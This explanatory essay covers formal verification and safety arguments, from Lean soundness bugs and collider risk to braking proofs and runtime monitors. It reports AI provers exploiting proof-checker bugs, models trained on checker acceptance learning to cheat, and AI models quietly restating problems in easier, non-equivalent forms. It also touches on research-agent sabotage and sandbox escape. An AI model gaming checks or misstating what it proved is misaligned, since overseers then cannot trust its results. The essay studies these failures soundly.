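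A more worrying bug came to light three days later, when Ramana Kumar published an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian quotes Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, on the cause. When the kernel processed certain definitions, it built a simplified version without the parameters that the original never used. It then checked only the simplified version, so it missed an invalid expression in the place of a dropped parameter. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. The developers had a first fix an hour later, and released it after a colleague had reviewed it and suggested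 improvements.

Lean's developers acknowledged that this bug also got past comparator. More surprisingly, Kumar's disproof passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker written in a different programming language. That version had an unrelated bug, and the false proof used both. De Moura reports that Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the earlier report about nanoda.

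An assessor cannot multiply the two checkers' chances of error to get the chance that both are wrong, just as with separately written versions of a program. Multiplying is least justified when someone is trying to get an invalid proof accepted, because an attacker who knows a bug in each checker can write a proof that exploits both. A second checker still makes the attack harder, because the attacker needs to find a bug in both.

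The developers then searched for further problems. In August, Lean listed several more soundness fixes, including another bug that affected comparator. In September, Lean reported three new ways to prove a contradiction, all discovered by Daniel Selsam at OpenAI using the company's internal models:

- The kernel saved its answers about whether two expressions were equal in a way that made later answers depend on earlier questions.
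- The kernel skipped a safeguard when it could not tell whether a certain expression was a logical statement. Nanoda accepted the false proof based on this bug too.
- The runtime counted references to an object with a 32-bit counter, which could overflow on a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory.

The release notes from July to September describe eight soundness problems. The last was in the software beneath the kernel, not in the kernel's logic, much like the overflow in the Java search routine.

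Lean can also accept a false proof when its kernel is not at fault. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, presents a nonsensical proof that Lean marked as correct. The proof exploited a mismatch between the compiled version of a function for cutting up text and the function's logical description. Lean lets users base part of a proof on the output of compiled code. According to *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), they then have to trust the entire compiler as well as the kernel.

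These discoveries give little reason to raise Rushby's allowance of 10⁻⁵ for an unsound prover, because his figure concerned engineers who were trying to prove something true. All three bugs from September required deliberately constructed input, and ordinary source code would not have triggered them. In a mailing-list discussion with Schmalz, Paulson wrote that he had never seen a soundness bug spoil a piece of work, but had seen unrealistic models, incorrect axioms and irrelevant theorems spoil many.

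The figure for honest users is much less reassuring if the proof comes from an AI model rewarded in training for every proof the checker accepts, because such training also favours proofs that exploit a bug in the checker. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* describes a bet between two researchers on whether trained models will do this. The one who expects it argues that models trained in this way consistently learn to cheat. An assessor who receives a proof from such a model should therefore use several up-to-date checkers and treat the figure as too low.

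Better software cannot settle whether the checker's logic is consistent. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) explains that for many safety claims, the logic only needs to be consistent. Suppose a logic proves that a program never breaks a certain rule, but the program breaks it at step 5,000 of its mathematical description. Working through those 5,000 steps would reveal the violation, and that calculation can be written as a proof in the same logic. The logic would then prove both that the program never breaks the rule and that it does, so it would be inconsistent. But Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent logic strong enough for ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Few people expect this to cause trouble in practice. De Moura describes the Collatz bug as a programming mistake, not a flaw in Lean's theory.

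### Proofs of the wrong statement

A perfect checker would still accept a correct proof of a statement that nobody meant to prove. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) gives the example of someone who defines integer multiplication wrongly in a proof assistant. Every theorem about that definition may then have a valid proof without being about multiplication.

Jones (2026), in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, warns that AI models make a particularly deceptive error of this kind. They rewrite the problem in a form that is easier to prove without showing that the two versions are equivalent, and sometimes they are not. Jones gives no figures for how often this happens.

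A definition that looks right can contain such an error. In Lean, subtraction between natural numbers never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. Suppose an AI model has to prove that a car stays behind the one in front. It records both positions in whole metres as natural numbers and states that the front car's position minus the rear car's is always at least zero. This is true of any two natural numbers, so the proof takes one line, and the theorem holds even if the cars have crashed. A reviewer could expose the mistake by checking that the specification is false for two overlapping cars.

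The software around a checker can also report success when no proof has been checked. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* describes a bug in older versions of Lean that let a proof-search command report success without producing a theorem the kernel had checked. It recommends that people who evaluate AI provers use corrected versions, list the axioms behind every proof and restrict the commands a model may use. These steps would catch a missing proof or an extra axiom, but not the overlapping cars, because that theorem is true and its proof uses nothing suspicious.

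### Setting fire to the atmosphere

Compiler developers can run a compiler millions of times to look for bugs that a proof didn't rule out, but physicists have sometimes had to judge by calculation alone whether an experiment would destroy the world.

In 1942, Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might ignite the air. If the explosion made the air hot enough, nitrogen nuclei would fuse and release energy, which could heat the surrounding air and spread the reaction over the whole planet. Hans Bethe soon calculated that this was extremely unlikely, and the Manhattan Project tested the first bomb in July 1945. The best-known written analysis, by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, dates from August 1946, after several bombs had been detonated.

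A fusion reaction can spread through the air only if it heats the air faster than the air loses heat. At the temperatures fusion requires, electrons in the air radiate a great deal of energy. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller assumed that nitrogen nuclei fuse more readily than they thought realistic, and still found that the air would lose energy faster than it gained it at every temperature. They concluded that the reaction was unlikely to sustain itself, but recommended further work because the argument was complicated and lacked a good experimental basis.

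The calculation's form suits a safety argument because it only has to show that nitrogen fuses below a certain rate, so a moderate error in the estimated rate doesn't invalidate the conclusion. But using a high estimate for one reaction doesn't protect against another reaction that the physicists left out.

American weapon designers made this second kind of mistake eight years later. They expected the Castle Bravo test of 1 March 1954 to yield between 4 and 8 megatons, but it yielded 15. They had wrongly assumed that lithium-7, one of the two forms of lithium in the fuel, would contribute almost nothing. Fallout reached inhabited parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

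Ord and colleagues classify this as a failure of the model, because the designers understood the underlying theory. A proof checker would not have helped, since it could only have confirmed that the yield followed from the reactions the designers had listed. The designers were experts who knew that a mistake could be deadly, yet the yield was almost twice their upper estimate. One failure does not provide an error rate, because nobody has counted the comparable predictions that turned out right, but it makes it hard to claim that such calculations almost never fail.

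### Particle colliders

Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York in 2000, physicists considered whether it might produce "strangelets", hypothetical lumps of matter containing a type of quark that ordinary atoms lack. A stable, negatively charged strangelet might convert everything it touched into strange matter until it had consumed the earth.

One reassuring argument about colliders is that cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have hit the moon for billions of years with more energy than colliders can produce, and the moon is still there. But a cosmic ray hits a particle that is standing still, so whatever it produces flies off at high speed and has little time to react. In a collider, two beams meet head on and could leave a strangelet almost at rest.

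Physicists therefore estimated how many strangelets cosmic rays would produce by colliding with each other in space. They assumed that magnetic fields in the galaxy would slow the strangelets down until new stars absorbed them. If strangelets were dangerous, those stars would explode, so the number of exploding stars that astronomers observe sets a limit on the danger. The physicists calculated a risk of less than two in a billion for each year the collider ran.

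Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in this argument. If each has a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, there is a 0.3% chance that at least one does, which is more than a million times the calculated risk. One error in the safety case was found only after the collider had been running for five years. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because anyone alive to consider it must live on a planet that has survived, whether the danger was high or low.

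Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the argument by considering when planets form. If such disasters were common, few planets would survive for long, and observers would mostly find themselves on planets that formed early. The earth formed fairly late, so disasters must be rare. Tegmark and Bostrom put the risk from accelerators at less than one in a trillion per year. This figure is lower than the old one, but it also depends on a model of planet formation and on disputed reasoning about observers.

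The Large Hadron Collider raised a different fear, that it might create tiny black holes. In 2008, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano argued that these would be harmless. Two of their three arguments were as follows. First, several physical theories imply that such black holes would evaporate at once. Second, if they did not evaporate, they would probably keep an electric charge. Cosmic rays would already have made charged black holes like these, which would have stopped inside the earth, and the earth has survived.

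The third argument assumes that the black holes neither evaporate nor stay charged. Most would then grow too slowly to destroy the earth before its natural end. Any that grew faster would also grow quickly inside white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop the fast black holes that cosmic rays would make. These black holes would soon destroy the stars, but astronomers observe very old ones.

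This is a multi-legged argument, in which each leg is there in case the previous ones fail. The legs share some physics, so doubts about them are not fully independent, but Ord and colleagues still consider three arguments much better than one. The last depends least on untested theory, because it relies on stars that people can see.

Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was no significant risk, but gave no probability. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano gave a figure of less than 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk. By the formula, this cannot be an overall estimate of the risk. Even if the argument had only a one in a million chance of being flawed, and a flawed argument meant only a one in a million chance of disaster, the risk would be 10⁻¹², which is 10²⁸ times higher.

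Ord and colleagues asked what someone would have to believe to accept running the Large Hadron Collider. Suppose society tolerated an expected loss of 1,000 lives. With 6.5 billion people on earth at the time, the probability of disaster would have to be below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. If the safety argument had a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought this was too bold to assume without further argument, and wanted that argument before the collider started.

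A physicist could answer that most conceivable flaws in the argument would leave the earth safe. For example, someone might have miscalculated how fast black holes grow, which would not matter if the collider produces none. I therefore find a figure below 0.15% quite plausible, but that is a judgement about physics and cannot be derived from the formula. The collider has been running for most of the time since 2010 without destroying the earth, but Tegmark and Bostrom's objection implies that our survival alone should not reassure us much.

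## Whether the premises can be supported when the system cannot be tried

Nobody could run the Large Hadron Collider a few hundred times to find out whether it would destroy the earth. But one premise of its safety argument was that very old white dwarfs exist, and astronomers could check that with telescopes. When nobody can try a whole system often enough, defenders of proof hope to test the premises of the proof separately in the same way, where a failed test does little harm.

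Rushby (2017) notes in *Assurance and Assurance Cases* that computers can help prove that a specification meets the requirements and that the implementation meets the specification, because these claims compare one document with another. Showing that the requirements express what the customer wants and that the assumptions describe the world correctly requires different evidence.

### Sorting the premises of the stopping-distance theorem

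The vehicle in the stopping-distance theorem stops from 20 m/s within 50 metres if it brakes at 5 m/s² or more and reacts within half a second. Engineers can measure the braking rate on a test track with worn tyres, a full load and a wet surface. They can do this without a real obstacle, so a bad result causes no collision. They can also time the reactions, and for simple software they can even prove the program's worst-case running time.

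An operator also needs the sensors to detect obstacles 50 metres away. Sensors make mistakes, but engineers can try to put a limit on how often. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose three separate sensing systems, using cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), and a car that follows the majority. Suppose each system misses a danger with probability at most p per hour. The majority is wrong only if two systems miss the danger together. If their mistakes are independent, each of the three pairs does this with probability at most p², which gives 3p² in total. False alarms can also cause accidents, because a car that brakes hard for nothing may be hit from behind. Adding the same limit for these gives

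6p².

To keep the failure rate of the whole below 10⁻⁹ per hour, the rate for each system, p, can be at most about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵. By the 3/n rule, engineers could show this with about 230,000 hours of recorded driving without a mistake for each system, instead of three billion hours for the whole.

The saving depends on the systems failing independently. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow them to fail together up to c times as often as independent systems would, which raises the limit to 6cp². But the recordings are far too short to measure c. At this value of p, two independent systems would make the same mistake at once about once in six billion hours. Even at a hundred times that rate, it would happen only once in 60 million hours on average. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues instead argue from how the sensors work. Radar works in bad weather but can mistake a harmless metal object for a danger.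 Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but a camera tends to miss things while lidar tends to report things that are not there. This argument is sensible, and the claim of 10⁻⁹ depends on it more than on the recordings.

The last premise is that the other premises leave out nothing relevant. The theorem assumes, for example, that the obstacle stands still. A cyclist riding towards the vehicle at 5 m/s covers 22.5 metres in the 4.5 seconds the vehicle needs to stop, so the vehicle has to detect her from 72.5 metres away. Engineers can measure how fast cyclists ride if they think to consider cyclists, but no experiment directly shows that they have considered everything relevant.

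Trying to prove a theorem can reveal some of these omissions. Muehlhauser's interview *André Platzer on Verifying Cyber-Physical Systems* contains an example from Platzer, a computer scientist who develops methods for proving that computer-controlled machines are safe. His group had proved that a robot avoids stationary obstacles. When they let the obstacles move, the proof failed until they assumed a maximum speed. The resulting controller kept away from narrow doorways, which annoyed the researchers until they realised that something could come round the corner too fast for the robot to avoid. A controller that other developers had written without a proof collided with obstacles in this situation, and those developers confirmed that partly hidden obstacles had been causing trouble in practice. But Platzer's group found the doorway problem through the proof because their model already contained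 moving obstacles. The proof would not have revealed a hazard missing from the model, such as a slippery floor.

### How small doubts add up

As with the two protection channels, an assessor can add the doubts about several premises without assuming that they are independent. The sum is an upper limit, called the union bound, on the probability that at least one premise is false.

Suppose an assessor gives these probabilities for a single emergency stop:

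| Doubt | Probability |
|---|---|
| The brakes are weaker than assumed | 1 in 10,000 |
| The vehicle reacts too late | 1 in 100,000 |
| The sensors miss the obstacle at 50 metres | 1 in 10,000 |
| Something else matters | 1 in 1,000 |

The sum is 0.121%, or about one in 830. The true figure cannot be below 0.1% either, because it is at least as large as the largest single doubt. Perfect brakes would reduce the sum by only 8%, while the premise that nobody can test directly accounts for 83% of it. (The sum limits the chance that the guarantee fails to apply. The chance of a crash is lower, since most obstacles come into view more than 50 metres ahead.)

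Rushby recommends accepting a premise as a "settled fact" once the evidence for it passes some threshold, and reasoning deductively from there. This lets reviewers check one step at a time, but it can hide the combined doubt across all the premises. If a case has 50 premises and the assessor is 99% sure of each, every premise may pass the threshold, yet the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 50%.

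### Choosing pessimistic bounds

Engineers who do not know a value exactly can often assume one on the safe side. If they set b to 4 m/s² in the stopping-distance proof, for example, they only have to support the claim that the braking rate never falls below that value.

Such bounds can make a system useless, as the 727-metre gap between cars would. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a driver who assumed the car in front could stop instantly would have to treat that car as if it were already standing still. At 30 m/s, with a braking deceleration of 10 m/s², the driver would need a gap of at least 45 metres, and many drivers on busy motorways keep much less.

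A supposed worst case may also be only a limit that very likely holds. Most cars cannot brake harder than about 9.8 m/s², but Koopman and colleagues note that better tyres, new brakes or aerodynamic changes can let a car do so. In their view, calling such a value the worst case "simply buries the problem".

Sometimes there is no safe side to err on. A car that brakes whenever any sensor reports an obstacle is less likely to hit something in front of it, but more likely to be hit from behind.

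Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the conditions into small sets, each with its own bounds and its own proof. Suppose a vehicle brakes at no less than 5 m/s² on dry roads, 4 on wet roads and 1 on ice. To stop from 20 m/s, it needs up to 50, 60 or 210 metres respectively. With a single bound for all roads, it would always have to allow 210 metres, but with three bounds it can allow 50 on a dry road. The assessor then has to estimate how often the vehicle picks the wrong set. If the vehicle mistakes ice for dry asphalt, all three proofs are still correct, but the vehicle relies on one that does not apply and may need 160 metres more than it has allowed.

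### Checking the model while the system runs

A system can also check the premises while it runs and fall back on a safe action if they fail, as Dalrymple and colleagues propose for advanced AI. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) shows how to derive the necessary checks from the model used in the safety proof.

Their main example is a water tank. A controller measures the level x at least once every ε seconds and sets the flow f, which can be up to one litre per second in or out. The tank holds m litres. The controller may choose any flow that satisfies

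f ≤ (m − x)/ε.

Before the next measurement, an inflow of f can add at most f·ε litres, which is no more than m − x, so the level stays at or below m. Since each step starts and ends at a safe level, the tank never overflows in the model.

ModelPlex derives three checks from such a model:

- The controller monitor checks that the chosen flow obeys the rule, and replaces it with a safe choice if it does not.
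- The model monitor checks afterwards that the level changed as the model predicts and that the measurement came in time.
- The prediction monitor checks in advance whether the tank could overflow before the next measurement if the real flow differed from the model by up to a stated amount.

Suppose a 100-litre tank contains 99.5 litres and the controller measures the level every second. The rule allows an inflow of 0.5 litres per second. If a faulty valve lets in 0.7, the model monitor detects the mismatch a second later, after the tank has overflowed. A prediction monitor that allows for an error of 0.2 would prevent this overflow by limiting the chosen flow to 0.3. But if the valve lets in 0.6 more than it should, the tank overflows anyway.

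Mitsch and Platzer use a theorem prover to construct the checks and to prove that the safety proof applies to the system's actual behavior if the checks succeed. They assume that the real system stays within a known distance of the model between checks, and say that no guarantee is possible without some such limit. The designers also need adequate sensors and a safe action to fall back on. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to systems whose sensors give only partial information about their state.

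The method therefore requires only that the model is not too wrong, rather than that it is right. This premise is much easier to support, but somebody still has to decide how much error is acceptable. The checks also cover only the quantities in the model. They would detect a cracked tank, because the water level would fall, but not poison in the water.

The braking vehicle measures how well it can brake by braking, so the check may come too late. If it is 50 metres from an obstacle when it detects that the road allows only 4 m/s², it will still crash. It could test its brakes earlier on a clear stretch, but the road may be different further on.

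### Narrowing the specification

If nobody can support the premises for a strong claim, developers can prove a weaker one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues designed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which includes the rule for following distance, to allow this. No car can rule out being hit, so they specify only how it must behave. They turn the duty of care, a legal principle that people should take reasonable care when their actions could harm others, into mathematical rules for situations such as following another car, cutting in and driving where the view is limited.

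The proof for following another car works by induction. No collision can happen while the gap is at least the safe distance. Once the gap is shorter, the rear car must respond. It may accelerate only within a set limit during its reaction time, and must then brake at a minimum rate until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The safe distance is the gap from which this response avoids a collision (with the correction by Koopman and colleagues for rear cars with better brakes). Each dangerous episode therefore ends without a crash, and the same argument applies to the next one. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a version of the proof for movement along the lane in the theorem prover KeYmaera X.

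These rules can also be checked while the car is driving. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes a design in which an unverified system normally controls the car. When the gap becomes too short, a simple controller takes over and carries out the proved response, so developers can use a neural network to drive without proving anything about it.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also proved that there would be no accidents if all road users followed the rules. But the rules for the car depend on the assumption that other people behave reasonably, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to decide what counts as reasonable. For example, they assume that someone standing in a residential street may speed up at 2 m/s² for half a second and then slow down at the same rate. She would cover 25 centimetres in each phase, so the car has to stay at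 least 50 centimetres away. This assumption could be wrong for a child chasing a ball, who may not slow down at all.

*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) calls the line between assertive and aggressive driving social, because it depends on what a particular society accepts. Regulators can define such a line without being able to make people observe it.

The car can meet this specification and still kill someone. Suppose it follows another car at the proper distance, and that car swerves at the last moment to avoid a stationary vehicle. The following car may have no room to swerve and too little distance to stop. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that nobody may be clearly responsible for the crash. A proof that the car never causes an accident doesn't establish how often its passengers will be in one, which has to be estimated from traffic data.

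### Premises that resist all three methods

A bound, a run-time check or a narrower claim can support most premises about brakes and sensors, but four other kinds of premise are much harder to support.

The list of hazards may be incomplete. Rushby gives the example of one component overheating another, which an analysis of the software alone would miss. Engineers cannot know how large a margin to leave for a hazard they have not thought of. A monitor may catch an unknown hazard, but only if the hazard changes something the monitor measures and leaves time to react. Developers can prove a claim that is limited to the hazards on their list, but that claim no longer means that the system is safe.

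The online post *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* shows how such a list of assumptions grows. It argues that developers could combine a verified kernel, measured sensor failure rates and Responsibility-Sensitive Safety to build a car with a provable limit on its risk. The original text made the guarantee depend on correct sensors and on the behaviour of other cars. Later edits added assumptions about pedestrians who jump into the road, other illegal acts, meteors and lightning.

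Two teams can estimate how many hazards they have missed if they search separately and then compare their lists. Suppose one team finds 40 hazards and the other 30, and 24 are on both lists. The second team found 24 of the first team's 40, or 60%. If it found 60% of all hazards, there are 50 in total, so the two teams together have found 46 and missed 4. But this assumes that a hazard one team overlooks is no harder for the other to find. That can be false. For example, two teams looking for hazards to the radar at Thule would probably both have overlooked the moon.

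Developers also need a definition of harm. Platzer worked on ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of possible collisions. Even for a goal that sounds as clear as avoiding all collisions, the designers had to decide how to discourage needless manoeuvres and what to assume about pilots and other aircraft. After years of expert work, Platzer saw an interim version that was "optimal" by its stated objectives, but nobody would have wanted it. Banning everything that might count as harm would rule out most useful actions, and a monitor can't check for harm without a definition. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety avoids the difficulty by borrowing a definition from the law, which has centuries of cases about careless people.

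Some arguments, such as the debate safety case, depend on human judgement about questions whose answers nobody can check. Suppose judges make mistakes on 2% of mathematical questions with known answers. An assessor might cautiously assume 10% for open research questions, but would need the answers to know whether that is high enough. Comparing several judges reveals where they disagree, but not the mistakes they share. The developers could claim only that the judges would accept the answer, rather than that it is true, and test that, but a persuasive false answer would also satisfy this claim.

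Finally, the system may meet conditions unlike those in any test. In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) imagines a delivery robot that has trained mainly in the main corridor of a warehouse. The robot finds a shortcut that its model of the warehouse rates as safe, but the model omits the forklifts that use the shortcut. Delgrange proposes that the robot keep estimating how reliable its model is in each area and treat poorly explored routes as uncertified. This run-time check is promising, and it works if the robot can detect where its model is unreliable. That is easier for corridors than for, say, people's reactions to a new kind of advice.

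A system that chooses its own actions can also favor actions that its model gets wrong. Suppose a robot's model overrates one route in 1,000 and rates the rest correctly. If the robot picks routes at random, it will use an overrated one 0.1% of the time. If it compares 1,000 routes and takes the one that looks best, there is about a 63% chance that at least one of them is overrated (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), and it may well choose that one. An engineer who checks the model on random routes would report an error rate of 0.1%, which is accurate for those routes but far too reassuring about the ones the robot chooses.

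### Which premises an advanced AI system would need

The answer depends on what the developers claim. The table compares four claims, three of them about systems described earlier.

| Claim | Complete list of hazards | Definition of harm | Judgement nobody can check | Conditions unlike the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI cannot send data out of its sandbox | Needed, for every way out | Not needed | Not needed | Partly: a proof covers all inputs to the software, but not unusual effects on the hardware |
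| The DNA machine never makes a listed pathogen | Needed for tampering and faults | Replaced by the list | Not needed | Partly: the machine's task hardly changes |
| The research agent does not sabotage its research | Needed, for every kind of sabotage | Needed, to say what counts as sabotage | Needed | Needed, though continued training may help |
| The AI can act freely in the world without causing a catastrophe | Needed | Needed | Needed, if people judge its plans | Needed |

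The sandbox claim is the easiest to support, but it doesn't cover what happens when somebody reads the AI's output and acts on it. To cover that, the developers have to add a claim that the output is honest or harmless, which depends on some of the premises that the sandbox claim doesn't need.

*Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* suggests borrowing from the law again for AI systems that could help with biological weapons. It is illegal for a person to give material help to a bioterrorist, so developers could forbid an AI from giving the same help and accept many false alarms. But the post concedes that for an AI that might act dangerously on its own, somebody has to work out what "safe" means before a proof can be meaningful.

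### What defenders and sceptics conclude

Like Dalrymple and colleagues, Platzer replies to sceptics that nobody can avoid relying on a model. In the interview, he discusses the researcher Levitt's argument that robots in open surroundings will meet events that no model anticipates, and should therefore weigh up their decisions as they go. Platzer answers that this needs even more models, for example of what the robot believes, how its observations change those beliefs and the drawbacks of each action. He would rather engineers kept careful track of every assumption, because he thinks unstated ones do the most damage.

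Platzer also accepts much of what sceptics say. He says verification reduces the question of whether a system is correct to whether the model is right, and warns that a mistaken model can lead to "a true, undeniable proof, which just does not apply to reality".

Sceptics doubt that anyone can support the stated assumptions in the cases that matter most. Delgrange, who wants to combine learning with proof, writes that existing methods often assume an accurate model of whatever matters for safety, or cannot handle large problems. Delgrange adds that these assumptions "collapse" in open-ended environments, which limits the methods where people most need guarantees. Koopman and colleagues point out that even for sensor noise, there is always some probability that a run of bad readings will cause an accident, though it may be tiny.

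Whether separate tests can support a proof depends largely on whether its premises stay true when the system changes. Updating the driving software does not weaken a car's brakes, but it may change how other drivers react. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue against simulators on this ground. Engineers may show that a simulator predicts accidents accurately for one driving program, but a new program might do something odd once in 100 million cases that confuses human drivers, and the simulator may not include their reaction. Each new program therefore puts the premise about other drivers in doubt again.

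This difficulty is greater for an advanced AI that can persuade people, write software and make plans of its own. Its developers can test the locks, processors and network cables before they switch it on. They can also study how people respond to weaker AI models, but applying those results to the new one requires the further premise that people will respond to it in much the same way.
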